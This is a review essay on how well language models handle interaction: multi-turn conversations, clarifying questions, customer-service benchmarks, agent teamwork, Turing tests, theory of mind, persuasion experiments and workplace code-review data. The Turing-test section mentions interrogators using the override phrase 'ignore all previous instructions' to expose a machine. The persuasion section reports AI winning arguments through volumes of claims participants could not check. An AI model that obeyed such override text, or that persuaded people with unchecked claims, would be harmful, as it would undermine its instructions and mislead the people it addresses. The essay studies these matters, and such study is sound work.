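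The argument about size is also weak. Laban's models kept roughly 60% of their performance, whereas Liu and colleagues say that models of every size lose about 60%. Strong and weak models did keep similar shares, between 50% and 66%, but that doesn't tell us what training aimed at such conversations could achieve.

GPT-5.2 came out about eight months after GPT-4.1 and was much better at most expert tasks, yet it scored 48.5% on the four tasks in conversation, where GPT-4.1 had averaged 63% in the first study. The comparison is loose because Liu and colleagues put the pieces in a more logical order, though that should have made the conversations easier, if anything. It is still some evidence that interactive competence is harder to build than expertise, since the models' expertise improved over those months while their interactive competence apparently did not.

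### When to ask

In these experiments, the model received the missing facts whether or not it asked for them. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that had to ask. The researchers took long tasks from three existing tests and deleted one or two details from each instruction. A deleted detail could be the goal, a limit such as a budget, the location of a file, or a piece of background knowledge. The agents could question a simulated user, who would answer only questions about the deleted details. The researchers then ran agents on each of the 285 altered tasks to find out whether the deletion mattered. In some cases the agents always failed without the detail, and in others they could work it out.

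These are the results for four models on 100 tasks with various software tools and 100 coding tasks. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded:

| Model | Tool tasks: attempts with a question | Solved without a user → with one | Coding tasks: attempts with a question | Solved without a user → with one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% → 74% | 81% | 69% → 91% |
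| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39% → 71% | 11% | 79% → 79% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 46% → 72% | 12% | 69% → 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44% → 65% | 0% | 73% → 72% |

Before the deletions, these models solved between 87% and 100% of the tool tasks. GPT-5.2 asked about nearly everything, including many of the 20 tool tasks in which agents could infer the missing detail. Sonnet gained 32 points, as GPT-5.2 did, with fewer than half as many questions. On the coding tasks, however, the other models hardly asked at all, and GPT-5.2 benefited from asking so often.

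Whether GPT-5.2 asks too much depends on how much an interruption burdens the user, which Pu and colleagues didn't measure. They did vary how they described the user to the agent. Sonnet asked 266 questions over 300 attempts when told that the user was sitting beside it and waiting to help. When told that the user was a very busy executive, it asked 124 and made less progress. Developers can evidently adjust how often a model asks, but it is harder to get it to ask only when the answer matters.

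Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ClarifyMT-Bench*, tested how well models choose between asking and answering at each turn of an ordinary conversation. They wrote 1,020 ambiguous requests and continued each with six types of simulated user, who answered precisely, answered vaguely, changed the subject, contradicted themselves, gave false information or refused to say more. They mainly concluded that models answer too early, especially as the conversation goes on. GPT-4.1 chose correctly 78% of the time on the first turn and 56% on the third, and the small model Qwen-2.5-7B fell from 87% to 21%.

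The results by type of user complicate this conclusion. When users were vague, evasive, inconsistent or wrong, the correct choice was to ask another question, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so more than 90% of the time. With users who had just given a precise answer, it chose correctly only 37% of the time, because it kept asking. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose correctly only 15% of the time with users who had refused to say more, because it went on questioning them. So the weaker models mostly asked too little, while some of the stronger ones kept asking when they should have acted. The scoring allowed only asking or acting, but a person in doubt can do both, for example by booking the usual restaurant and mentioning that it's easy to change.

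Luo and colleagues also built a system that tracks which details are missing, guesses the user's type, and then decides. It raised Qwen-2.5-7B's average from 58% to 88%. Part of this gain may not carry over to real conversations, because the system sorts users into the same six types that the researchers used to build the test.

After asking a good question, a model must still be able to use the reply. In *Clarification Is Not Enough*, Su and Healey (2026) trained two small models on conversations about company accounts, some of which were ambiguous and called for a question. The models almost never asked one before training, but afterwards they asked in about 70% of the ambiguous cases. When they rightly chose to ask, one model reached the correct answer in only 28% of cases and the other in 18%. Su and Healey conclude that using the reply is now the harder step. Their figures include cases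 in which the model asked about the wrong thing and got nothing useful back, so poor questions still explain some of the wrong answers. The models also had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models, and the answers often required arithmetic, at which larger models are much better.

Stronger models have a similar weakness when the reply is confusing. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *HoosierHelp*, built a test around 3,971 real social services in Indiana, such as food banks and help with utility bills. The model talks to a simulated person in need, searches a database by place, time, documents and other conditions, and recommends a service. Some of these people are impatient or ramble. Others contradict themselves once, for instance by saying both that Thursday morning suits them and that they can't do it, but they give the correct answer if the model asks which is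 true.

With straightforward users, GPT-5.4 entered exactly the right search conditions in 58% of conversations and recommended the right service in 81%. With users who contradicted themselves, these figures fell to 8% and 19%. All seven models entered the right conditions in less than 15% of these conversations. The models also struggled when nothing in the database matched a person's first choice and they had to ask which condition the person would relax. Most adults would ask the caller about Thursday, but Li and colleagues didn't test any people, and a tired volunteer who needs six facts from each caller would also make mistakes.

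### A customer, some tools and a rulebook

The best-known test of this kind is *τ-bench* (tau-bench), which Yao and colleagues at the software company Sierra introduced in 2024. The model being tested plays a customer-service agent for a shop or an airline. It has tools for looking up and changing orders, and a written policy with rules such as which tickets customers may change. An LLM plays the customer, with private instructions about what the customer wants. At the end, a program compares the database with the state it should be in, so nobody has to judge the conversation.

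Yao and colleagues also introduced a measure called *pass^k*, the chance that a model succeeds in all of *k* separate attempts at the same task. A shop that handles thousands of similar requests cares more about this than about whether the model can succeed once. If *pᵢ* is the chance of success in one attempt at task *i*, and the attempts are independent, then

pass^k = average of *pᵢ*ᵏ over all tasks

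If a model has a 90% chance of succeeding at each task, its chance of succeeding eight times in a row is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. The table of agents that could ask questions used a much looser measure, which required only one success in three attempts. The same model would score 1 − 0.1³, or 99.9%, on that measure.

The drop from one attempt to eight also depends on how the failures are spread across tasks. If a model always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and never on the tenth, it scores 90% however often it tries. In the original paper, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single attempts at the shop tasks and had a pass^8 of just under 25%. If every task had been equally hard for it, pass^8 would have been about 2%. So it could do some tasks almost every time, but its results on many others varied from one attempt to the next.

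A successor, τ²-bench, appeared in June 2025 and added a telephone company as a third setting. Here the customer also has to act, for example by restarting a phone or changing its settings, and the agent has to talk them through it. Each side can see and change only part of the situation, so the task is a form of decentralised planning, whose worst cases are very hard in theory. In practice, models did very well on it within months. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that GPT-5 had scored 97% on the telephone tasks, where no earlier model had passed 49%. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 99.3% on the telephone tasks and 91.9% on the shop tasks.

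Scores on the telephone tasks are therefore at their ceiling. Scores on the shop tasks look close to it, but both figures are for single attempts, and a model that succeeded 91.9% of the time on every task would succeed eight times in a row only about 51% of the time. Some of the remaining failures also come from flaws in the test. In one airline task, the response scored as correct was to refuse a customer who wanted to change a basic ticket. Claude Opus 4.5 noticed that the policy let the customer upgrade the ticket and then change it, and the test counted this as a failure.

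These scores rose as quickly as those on many expert examinations, which counts against the claim that interactive competence is always harder to build. But the tests leave out much of what makes dealing with people difficult. The customer has a definite goal and will state it, and the policy specifies what the agent must find out before it acts. Models handle conversations badly when nobody has told them what to ask. The agent's task in these tests is closer to the way MYCIN collected facts from a doctor than to working out which Italian restaurant Maya meant.

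### Agents as partners

Researchers studied cooperation well before LLMs, and their early tests used games. In a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, two cooks share a cramped kitchen and have to deliver soups without getting in each other's way. Carroll and colleagues found in 2019 that agents trained by playing with copies of themselves did very well together but badly with people. They had learned to play as if their partner would move exactly as they would. Agents trained with a model of human play did better with real people.

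The problem is clearer in the card game Hanabi, where players can see everyone's cards except their own and may exchange only a few hints. Good teams therefore develop conventions about what a hint implies, but agents that train together invent conventions that nobody else knows. In a 2020 experiment by Hu and colleagues, one kind of agent averaged about 24 points out of 25 with its usual partner and under 3 with partners that had trained separately by the same method. Hu and colleagues largely solved this by training agents to avoid arbitrary conventions.

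LLMs share a language and the conventions of people who write in it, which gives them an advantage here, but they still have difficulty working together. *CooperBench*, published in January 2026, gives two coding agents different features to add to the same program. The agents can write to each other, and each feature is feasible on its own, but the changes may conflict if the agents don't coordinate. On average, success rates were about 30% lower when two agents shared the work than when one agent did both parts. The agents sent vague or badly timed messages, broke commitments they had made, and misjudged what their partner was doing.

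Two people working on the same program also lose time to coordination, but they work together because one person can't do everything. An agent that can do both halves itself has less need of a partner. The result is therefore a smaller problem for software made by agents alone than for software that agents make with people, because an agent can't simply take over the human partner's role.

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied debates, in which several models answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. They compared 3,211 debates that ended in a wrong answer with 500 that ended in a right one. Mistakes in reasoning were equally common in both, at about 35%. But the models settled on an answer too soon in 71% of the failed debates and 20% of the successful ones, and stuck to a wrong understanding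 of the question in 60% and 8% respectively. Much of the damage came in the second round, when the models first saw the other answers.

Some of this contrast follows from how the categories are defined, since a debate that ends with the wrong answer has failed to correct it. Pitre and colleagues' comparisons of different set-ups are more informative. Increasing a team from three models to seven did not significantly reduce failures, and neither did giving the models roles or a leader. On questions that require combining several facts, letting the models look up documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. On those questions, at least, the teams seem to have failed more because they lacked facts than because of how they were organised. The models ranged from very small to medium-sized, and none was among the strongest of 2026.

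### Training for the whole conversation

Developers usually train a model by rewarding single replies, and a complete, confident answer tends to get a higher reward than a question. *CollabLLM*, which Wu and colleagues presented in 2025, bases the reward on how well the whole conversation is likely to turn out. For each possible reply, the method simulates several further turns with an imitation user and estimates the outcome, counting both the quality of the result and the user's effort. A question that seems unhelpful on its own can then get a high reward because it leads to a better document later.

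Wu and colleagues applied this to a small Llama model. They report that it did writing, coding and mathematics tasks 18.5% better on average than the models they compared it with, and that LLM judges rated it 46.3% higher for interactivity. They then had 201 people write documents with its help. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher and people spent 10.4% less time. The gains with real people were smaller than one might have expected from the judges' ratings, but they came from a change in training, not from a larger model. That is hard to reconcile with Liu and colleagues' view that training can't help.

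Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, reward the question itself. They trained a small model, the clarifier, to sit alongside an agent in a version of τ-bench where customers begin with vague requests. Since the researchers write the customer's goal, they know what it is, and they can measure how much likelier the clarifier considers that goal after hearing the reply:

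reward = log *P*(goal | conversation, question, reply) − log *P*(goal | conversation)

They divide this by the length of the goal so that long goals don't count for more. If an exchange raises the probability from 10% to 40%, the reward before that division is log 4, or about 1.39. A polite question that gives the clarifier no new information gets zero reward, as does saying nothing.

Across five agents, the clarifier improved the success rate by 3.7% and added only 0.3 steps to each conversation. It was trained only on shop customers but also helped with airline customers. When Deng and colleagues instead rewarded questions that an LLM judge rated as good, the success rate fell to 13.2%, below the agent's 15.4% without a clarifier. The judge had presumably rated questions highly for sounding helpful.

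Maya's text message had no answer key, but a simulated Maya comes with a goal that the developer can look up and grade against. If interactive competence lagged mainly because it was hard to grade, methods like these should let it catch up. But models trained this way learn to deal with simulated users, who may not behave like real ones, and Deng and colleagues ran into this problem during training. When their simulated customers were too helpful, they revealed their goal in reply to any question, so the clarifier could earn its reward without learning to ask good ones. The researchers had to write a stricter customer who answered only specific and relevant questions.

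### Do simulated users resemble people?

In the medical experiment with members of the public, imitation patients did much better than real ones, and the illnesses that gave them trouble were different. The simulated users in this section's tests are even more orderly. Laban's simulated users always had the complete instruction and began with the main point, and they never misunderstood a word or gave up. Pu's knew exactly which detail was missing. Li's contradicted themselves once, at a planned point, and then told the truth.

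Laban and colleagues argue that real conversations must therefore go worse than their simulated ones. That is plausible for users who can't say what they want, but real users can also do things these simulated ones can't. If a chatbot told Jay that he would be ready in three hours, he would probably object at once that it had forgotten the melting. The simulated user just moves on to the next piece, and Liu and colleagues criticise it for not correcting wrong assumptions. People also learn from failure, so someone who has twice received the wrong program will often write a longer request the third time. The 39% figure could overestimate or underestimate the loss with real users, and we can't tell which from the simulations alone.

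Simulated users may also be too easy to understand because of the words they choose. Furnas and colleagues found that two people choose the same word for a thing less than a fifth of the time. An LLM playing a customer has learned its words from much the same text as the LLM serving that customer, so the two may agree on names more often than a person and a model would. None of these tests measured this, but a simple way to do so would be to have people and models describe the same objects.

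Simulated users are more reliable for testing models than for learning about people. Laban's controlled comparison gives the same model the same information in one message or in several, and it exposes a weakness that doesn't depend on how lifelike the user is. The same is true when a model is given a flat contradiction about Thursday and searches anyway. To estimate how much users lose, or how much a new training method will help them, researchers need at least a sample of real people, such as the 201 writers in Wu and colleagues' study.

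## Tests of machines' social skill

LLMs lose track of an instruction spread over several messages, but they now match or beat people on many direct tests of passing for a person, working out what somebody believes and changing a stranger's mind. These results are the strongest evidence against the claim that interactive competence is harder to build than expertise.

### Turing's game and ELIZA

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges written messages with a hidden man and woman and has to decide which is the woman, while the man pretends to be her. Turing asked whether interrogators would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. He also predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto,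 Isa and colleagues, 2026) points out that this was a separate forecast, not his standard for passing. In the version most researchers now use, a person and a machine each try to convince the interrogator that they are the human.

Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT wrote ELIZA, the first famous chatbot, in the mid-1960s. It searched each message for key words and filled in a template. If a user typed "I am unhappy", it could match "I am", add "unhappy" to a stock question and reply "How long have you been unhappy?" If it found no key word, it used a phrase such as "Please go on". Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, who can answer almost anything with a question without seeming odd.

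Some users confided in ELIZA, and Weizenbaum was alarmed at how much understanding they attributed to it. Researchers now call this tendency the *ELIZA effect*. Humphrey's gambler treats a roulette wheel in much the same way. The ELIZA effect complicates Turing's game, because a machine may pass as a result of the interrogator's generosity.

### Five minutes and a persona

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) used ELIZA to check for this. They had 126 students and 158 online participants play 1,023 games. In each game, an interrogator chatted with a person and a machine side by side for up to five minutes, then chose the one that seemed human. Interrogators who couldn't tell them apart would pick the machine about half the time.

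Every LLM received the goal of convincing the interrogator, the rules and some recent news. In some games the researchers also gave it a *persona*, an instruction to write like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Interrogators picked the machine as the human this often:

| Machine | Student games | Online games |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with the persona | 69% | 76% |
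| Llama 3.1 405B with the persona | 45% | 65% |
| GPT-4.5 without it | 28% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without it | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4o without it | 17% | 25% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% |

Across both groups, interrogators judged GPT-4.5 with the persona, rather than the real person, to be the human in 73% of games. Without the persona, they chose GPT-4.5 in 36% of games, and Jones and Bergen could not rule out that it did no better than ELIZA.

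This contrast fits the definition of an interaction problem. GPT-4.5 could write like a convincing young person when the researchers described one, but it was much worse at working out on its own what its judges would find convincing. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen similarly suggests that the models may be less able to "figure out what it would take to appear human-like" than to appear so.

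A score of 73% is also odd, since a perfect imitation should score 50%. Jones and Bergen explain that interrogators compare each partner with their own idea of how people and machines behave, and GPT-4.5 matched their idea of a person better than many people did. Some interrogators picked ELIZA as the human because they thought an AI would never be so rude. GPT-4.5 was told to play an introverted 19-year-old. The human players had no persona to follow, and might have done as well if they had been given the same one.

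Turing had imagined interrogators asking about chess and arithmetic, but only 12% of games included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings or experiences in half. They were right most often when they typed something bizarre or tried a trick, such as telling their partner to ignore all previous instructions, but few did. Jones and Bergen conclude that the game now measures how humanlike a machine seems more than how intelligent it is, but this is not a great drawback in a test of social skill.

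### Longer games and closer acquaintances

Five minutes may be too short to expose a machine, so Jones and Bergen repeated the test with another 205 people and games that always lasted 15 minutes. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. Players exchanged nearly three times as many messages. Interrogators picked GPT-5 as the human in 59% of its games, Llama in 56% and ELIZA in 17%. The extra time evidently didn't help the interrogators much. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), which asked people to tell real group discussions from LLM-written ones, also found no clear overall effect of length.

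A Finnish replication, *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), tested whether a smaller language and a less familiar culture would help judges identify the machine. The judges' final verdicts were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three. This is too few games to rule out a modest ability to spot the machine, because judges who were right 60% of the time in the long run could easily produce such a result.

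Interrogators might do better if they were more motivated. In Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria's *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025), participants in a stricter version of the test had to pass a quiz on the rules, talked to a person and a machine side by side, and earned a bonus for identifying them correctly. When the machine was instructed to imitate a person, they were right 71% of the time, compared with 44% in a two-minute chat with a single partner. But the machine was a very small model, Llama 3.2 1B, and the two versions differed in several ways. The experiment is good evidence that the set-up matters, but we can't infer much from it about how careful judges would do with GPT-5.

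Friends should be harder to fool than strangers because they share common ground. Wellyanto and colleagues built an LLM system from ten years of one author's private messages and had it impersonate that author in chats with the author's friends and colleagues. When interrogators had to choose between the system and a friend who was also impersonating the author, 7 of 10 chose the system. When the real author took part, 13 of 20 chose the author, but either result could be due to chance.

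The rules made the system's job easier. Players had to discuss a set problem, such as getting a baby elephant down from the roof of a skyscraper, and could lose their prize for asking unrelated personal questions. An interrogator therefore couldn't ask what she had given the author for a birthday, an obvious question between friends. Wellyanto and colleagues also describe the *Individual Turing Test*, in which acquaintances judged how plausible various replies were for a particular person. The imitations failed to convince acquaintances but did far better with strangers.

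### Where Maxi looks for his chocolate

Passing for a person takes some theory of mind, but psychologists test it more directly with a story. Maxi puts his chocolate in a blue cupboard and goes out. While he is away, someone moves it to a green cupboard. The person being tested has to say where Maxi will look for the chocolate when he comes back.

To answer, a child has to remember where Maxi left the chocolate, notice that he didn't see anybody move it, and keep his outdated belief separate from what she knows. She then has to use that belief to predict what he will do. This is called a *false-belief task*. Most three-year-olds point to the green cupboard, where the chocolate is, and most five-year-olds point to the blue one, where Maxi left it.

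*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts an early dispute about whether LLMs can work out what people believe. Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford, had an assistant who didn't know his hypothesis write 40 new tasks, so that no model could have memorised them. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, replied by making small changes to such tasks. In one familiar task, a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and believes it contains chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 still answered that the person expected chocolate, even though she could see the popcorn.

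Ullman's changes are strong evidence that GPT-3.5 relied on the familiar shape of the story, but weaker evidence about later models. In 2024, James Strachan and colleagues compared LLMs with people on a wider set of tasks. According to the summary in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, GPT-4 largely outperformed people, while GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2 had mixed results.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes *literal* theory of mind, which is identifying what someone believes, from *functional* theory of mind, which is using that knowledge to decide how to act. It reports that leading models match people on many tests but can still fail when the format changes slightly. Humphrey's apes needed the functional kind because they had to predict their rivals' next moves.

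In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) tested whether three fairly small models could tell what a character in a story knows and predict what the character will do. For example, a story might mention that the milk in a sealed carton has gone sour, and that a shopper carries the carton to the till. The model is asked whether she knows the milk is sour, and whether she will pay for it or complain. On stories with matched questions like these, Llama-3.1-8B was right about what the character knew 99.4% of the time, but about what the character would do only 28.9% of the time.

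Both questions offered two answers, so guessing would have scored about 50%. The score of 28.9% means that the model usually predicted what the character would do if she knew everything the reader knew, even though it had just answered correctly that she didn't. Adding a reminder of her belief to the question raised the score to 63.2%, and brief extra training on a solved example raised it to 69.7%. So the model could partly use information about her belief to predict her actions, but often needed a prompt to do so, like GPT-4.5 without its persona.

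Evidence from inside the models fits this account. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which Zhu and colleagues trained *probes*, simple programs for reading a particular fact from a network's internal activity. In two small models, the probes could separately recover what a character believed and what was actually true. This doesn't establish that the models used that information when they chose an answer.

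*Doing Things with Words* (2025) had GPT-4o-mini choose actions in simulated situations and found no consistent sign that it took account of other people's beliefs. The model is small by current standards, and the experiments didn't test bigger ones, which might have closed the gap between naming a belief and acting on it, as they did with Ullman's transparent bag.

### Out-arguing the champions

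Persuasion experiments test whether a model can change what a real person thinks. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI without knowing which, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change after a non-political chat with an AI.

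The human persuaders included winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the proposals, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three of them returned for a second round after eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

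| Human persuaders | Points they moved opinions | Further points AI moved them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last figure compares the coached debaters with the AI's results in the same round, which were slightly better than its overall average. The AI persuaders were leading models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In the first two experiments, none of the 275 human persuaders had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

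In the fourth experiment, participants talked either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to canvassers whose firm had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a non-political chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and Claude by about 21 pence.

Much of the AI's lead came from speed. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters. The constraint also cut the number of checkable factual claims it made per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all kinds of persuader, the number of checkable claims predicted persuasiveness very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could hardly tell when their partner was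 wrong about the facts.

The machines owed their lead over people to the volume of their writing, but an AI that ties with champion debaters when it writes no faster than they do is already an expert persuader by any ordinary standard. Participants in the donation experiment also found Claude more empathetic and enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers.

A better objection is that the persuaders already knew their goal, which was to bring a stranger closer to a position the researchers had assigned. Every fact in favour of that position helped. In Bean and colleagues' medical experiment, by contrast, the model first had to get the user's symptoms. A model can therefore be excellent at persuading people and still poor at finding out what they need.

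The effects also faded. In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, five to ten months after most of the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 to 0.4, which could not be distinguished from zero. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a second donation about four and a half months after the first.

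### Allies and emotions

A negotiator has to deal with people who have their own goals. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players make private deals about where to move their armies, then reveal all their moves at once, so anyone can break a promise. In 2022, researchers at Meta entered a program called CICERO in an anonymous online league. Over 40 games, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

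CICERO had two main parts. A planner predicted what each player would do, partly from their messages, and chose moves for CICERO and its allies. A language model then wrote messages that fitted the plan. This design let CICERO adjust when an ally changed plans. But in 2024 Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues ran about two dozen more games with people and concluded that CICERO won mainly through strategy and was still weak at persuasion and deception.

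Emotional-intelligence tests describe a situation and offer several answers about what someone feels or what would help. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five standard tests to six LLMs, including ChatGPT-4 and DeepSeek V3. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people in the tests' original studies. The researchers also had ChatGPT-4 write new questions for all five tests, and tried the new and original questions on 467 people.

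A 25-point gap is hard to dismiss, even though the two groups didn't take the tests together. But whoever wrote each question had already picked out the relevant facts, as doctors did when they wrote up cases for MYCIN. Someone whose flatmate comes home unusually quiet has to notice it first, then think of a response herself instead of choosing from four options.

### What a short meeting leaves out

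Most of these tests last minutes and take place between strangers who will never meet again. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) similarly argues that the classical Turing test covers only a narrow slice of natural conversation.

Typed tests hide how well a machine times its replies. Jones and Bergen's players took turns to send messages, and the researchers delayed the machine's replies to make them look typed. In speech, people answer within a fraction of a second, interrupt and murmur agreement. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners judged English responses from real speakers to be human 87% of the time, compared with 38% for the best speech system and 26% for GPT-4o. We can't tell from these rates how much timing contributed, because listeners could also have recognised a machine by an odd tone or choice of words. Newer systems may sound better.

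Strangers also have no later chance to hold each other to account. If Ben sent Maya 37 claims in favour of the restaurant round the corner, he might well win the argument about Friday, but if half of them turned out to be false, she would check everything he told her afterwards. Hackenburg and colleagues' persuaders ran no such risk, and the researchers warn that their results may not extend to persuaders whom people already know and trust. The tests also didn't require anybody to finish a piece of work with the machine, and models do get lost over many turns in such work. The goals stayed the same as well, except in Diplomacy. Maya might want the Italian place until she learns that her parents would rather eat at home, and she would then need a partner who notices that the booking no longer matters.

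The objection that these tests measure only the surface of social competence also applies to tests of expertise. A medical examination lasts a few hours and doesn't test how a doctor treats a patient who later returns with new symptoms. If short tests are evidence that machines have expert knowledge, they are also evidence that machines have social skill, and on short tests social skill did not come noticeably late. GPT-4 passed many professional examinations in 2023. GPT-4.5 passed for a person in early 2025, before any model could solve more than a small share of FrontierMath's hardest problems.

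That order counts against the view that dealing with people is generally harder than expert work. The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that models can have much of the ability a social task requires but not reliably use it unprompted. GPT-4.5 needed someone to describe the persona, and Llama needed a reminder of what the shopper believed. People seldom get such prompts in their everyday dealings with one another.

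## Records from workplaces and labour markets

Firms' records can cover years of work, whereas tests of social skill last only minutes. Software firms' records are especially detailed because every change to a program is logged with its date and author. Researchers can use these records to measure how much more code people produce with AI, and how much of that increase remains by the time finished programs reach users.

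### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. A *pull request* is a proposed change to a program, which other developers normally review before it is merged into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows 802 of the company's developers and their 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

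Among the 564 developers who were active for at least three months, the average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. Other changes at the company over that time could have caused the rise, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and adjusted for the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same in those months.

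Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30 after she starts using AI, while those colleagues go from 20 to 24. Her output rose by a factor of 1.5 and theirs by 1.2, so the method attributes a factor of 1.5 / 1.2 = 1.25 to AI. In logarithms the division becomes a subtraction, which is why economists call the method *difference-in-differences*. The researchers' preferred version was roughly this:

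log(*y*) = developer's usual level + effect of the month + *β*₁ × (uses AI) + *β*₂ × log(1 + lines AI has already written for her)

Here *y* is the number of pull requests a developer makes in a month, *β*₁ is the immediate jump when she adopts AI, and *β*₂ measures how her output grows as she uses it more. At the level of use in April 2026, the two AI terms added 0.38 to the logarithm, a factor of about 1.46. Only 12% of extra output came immediately, and the rest accumulated over months of use.

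The size of the effect is uncertain because developers were not randomly assigned to use AI, and productive developers also accumulate AI-written code faster. Two other methods, which compared adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI, estimated increases of about 14% and 18%, but neither result firmly ruled out chance. He and his colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with time.

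The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Working longer explains at most a fifth of the gain. The company was an unusually favourable place for AI, with no limits on what developers could spend on it. Spending on Claude Code alone rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026.

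### Who read the code

The company now had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled, so careful reading did not keep up with the load. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an automated reviewer checked rose from about 19% to 84%.

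Review was therefore a bottleneck, and the company dealt with it mainly by letting work bypass it. So far this seems to have done no obvious damage. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, or open more bug fixes than new features soon after an AI-written change. But these measures would miss an undiscovered security hole, or code that will be hard to modify in two years.

Open-source projects seem to have responded in a similar way. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people made with AI were closed without explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got theirs approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did.

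A queue for review may have causes other than poor interaction. Reviewers have to check whether code works even if the AI understood the request perfectly. They also check whether the change is what the team wanted, which could reveal a misunderstanding. In the company's records, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer from first human review to merging and drew 9% more human comments, but did not go through more rounds of revision. If the AI had often built the wrong thing, reviewers would probably have sent more of it back, so most of the delay seems more likely to come from a shortage of attention.

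That evidence covers only what developers chose to submit. A developer may have spent an hour correcting the AI's misreadings before opening the pull request, and the records would not include it.

The age of the code is a better indicator of missing context. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects begun since 2022. In older projects the increase was 12%, which could be due to chance. Older code depends on more decisions that nobody wrote down, and unwritten decisions were also one of the obstacles in METR's first trial with experienced programmers. However, the newer projects used more modern technology, and He and colleagues could not separate its effect from that of missing context.

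### From lines of code to finished programs

A merged change is not yet a finished program. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest website for sharing code, through to the *release*, a numbered, packaged version with a list of changes.

Demirer and colleagues matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same calendar week a year earlier. Matching within the same year would have been misleading because many apparent non-adopters were using AI privately. However, anything else that changed between the two years could be mistaken for an effect of AI. To check for this, they ran the same analysis on coding tools that don't use AI and confirmed that the matched developers' activity had not already been diverging before adoption.

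They distinguished three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that take a task away and return with the result. For developers who adopted all three, output rose by these factors:

| What the researchers counted | Output after adoption, as a multiple of output before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 |
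| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The researchers explain the decline with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before it with fresh human effort. How well one can replace the other depends on a number called the *elasticity of substitution*. At zero, extra code is useless without extra human effort, and at high values one easily stands in for the other. Their estimate is 0.25. For a single stage, with equal weight on the incoming work *X* and the human effort *H*, that gives

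output = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

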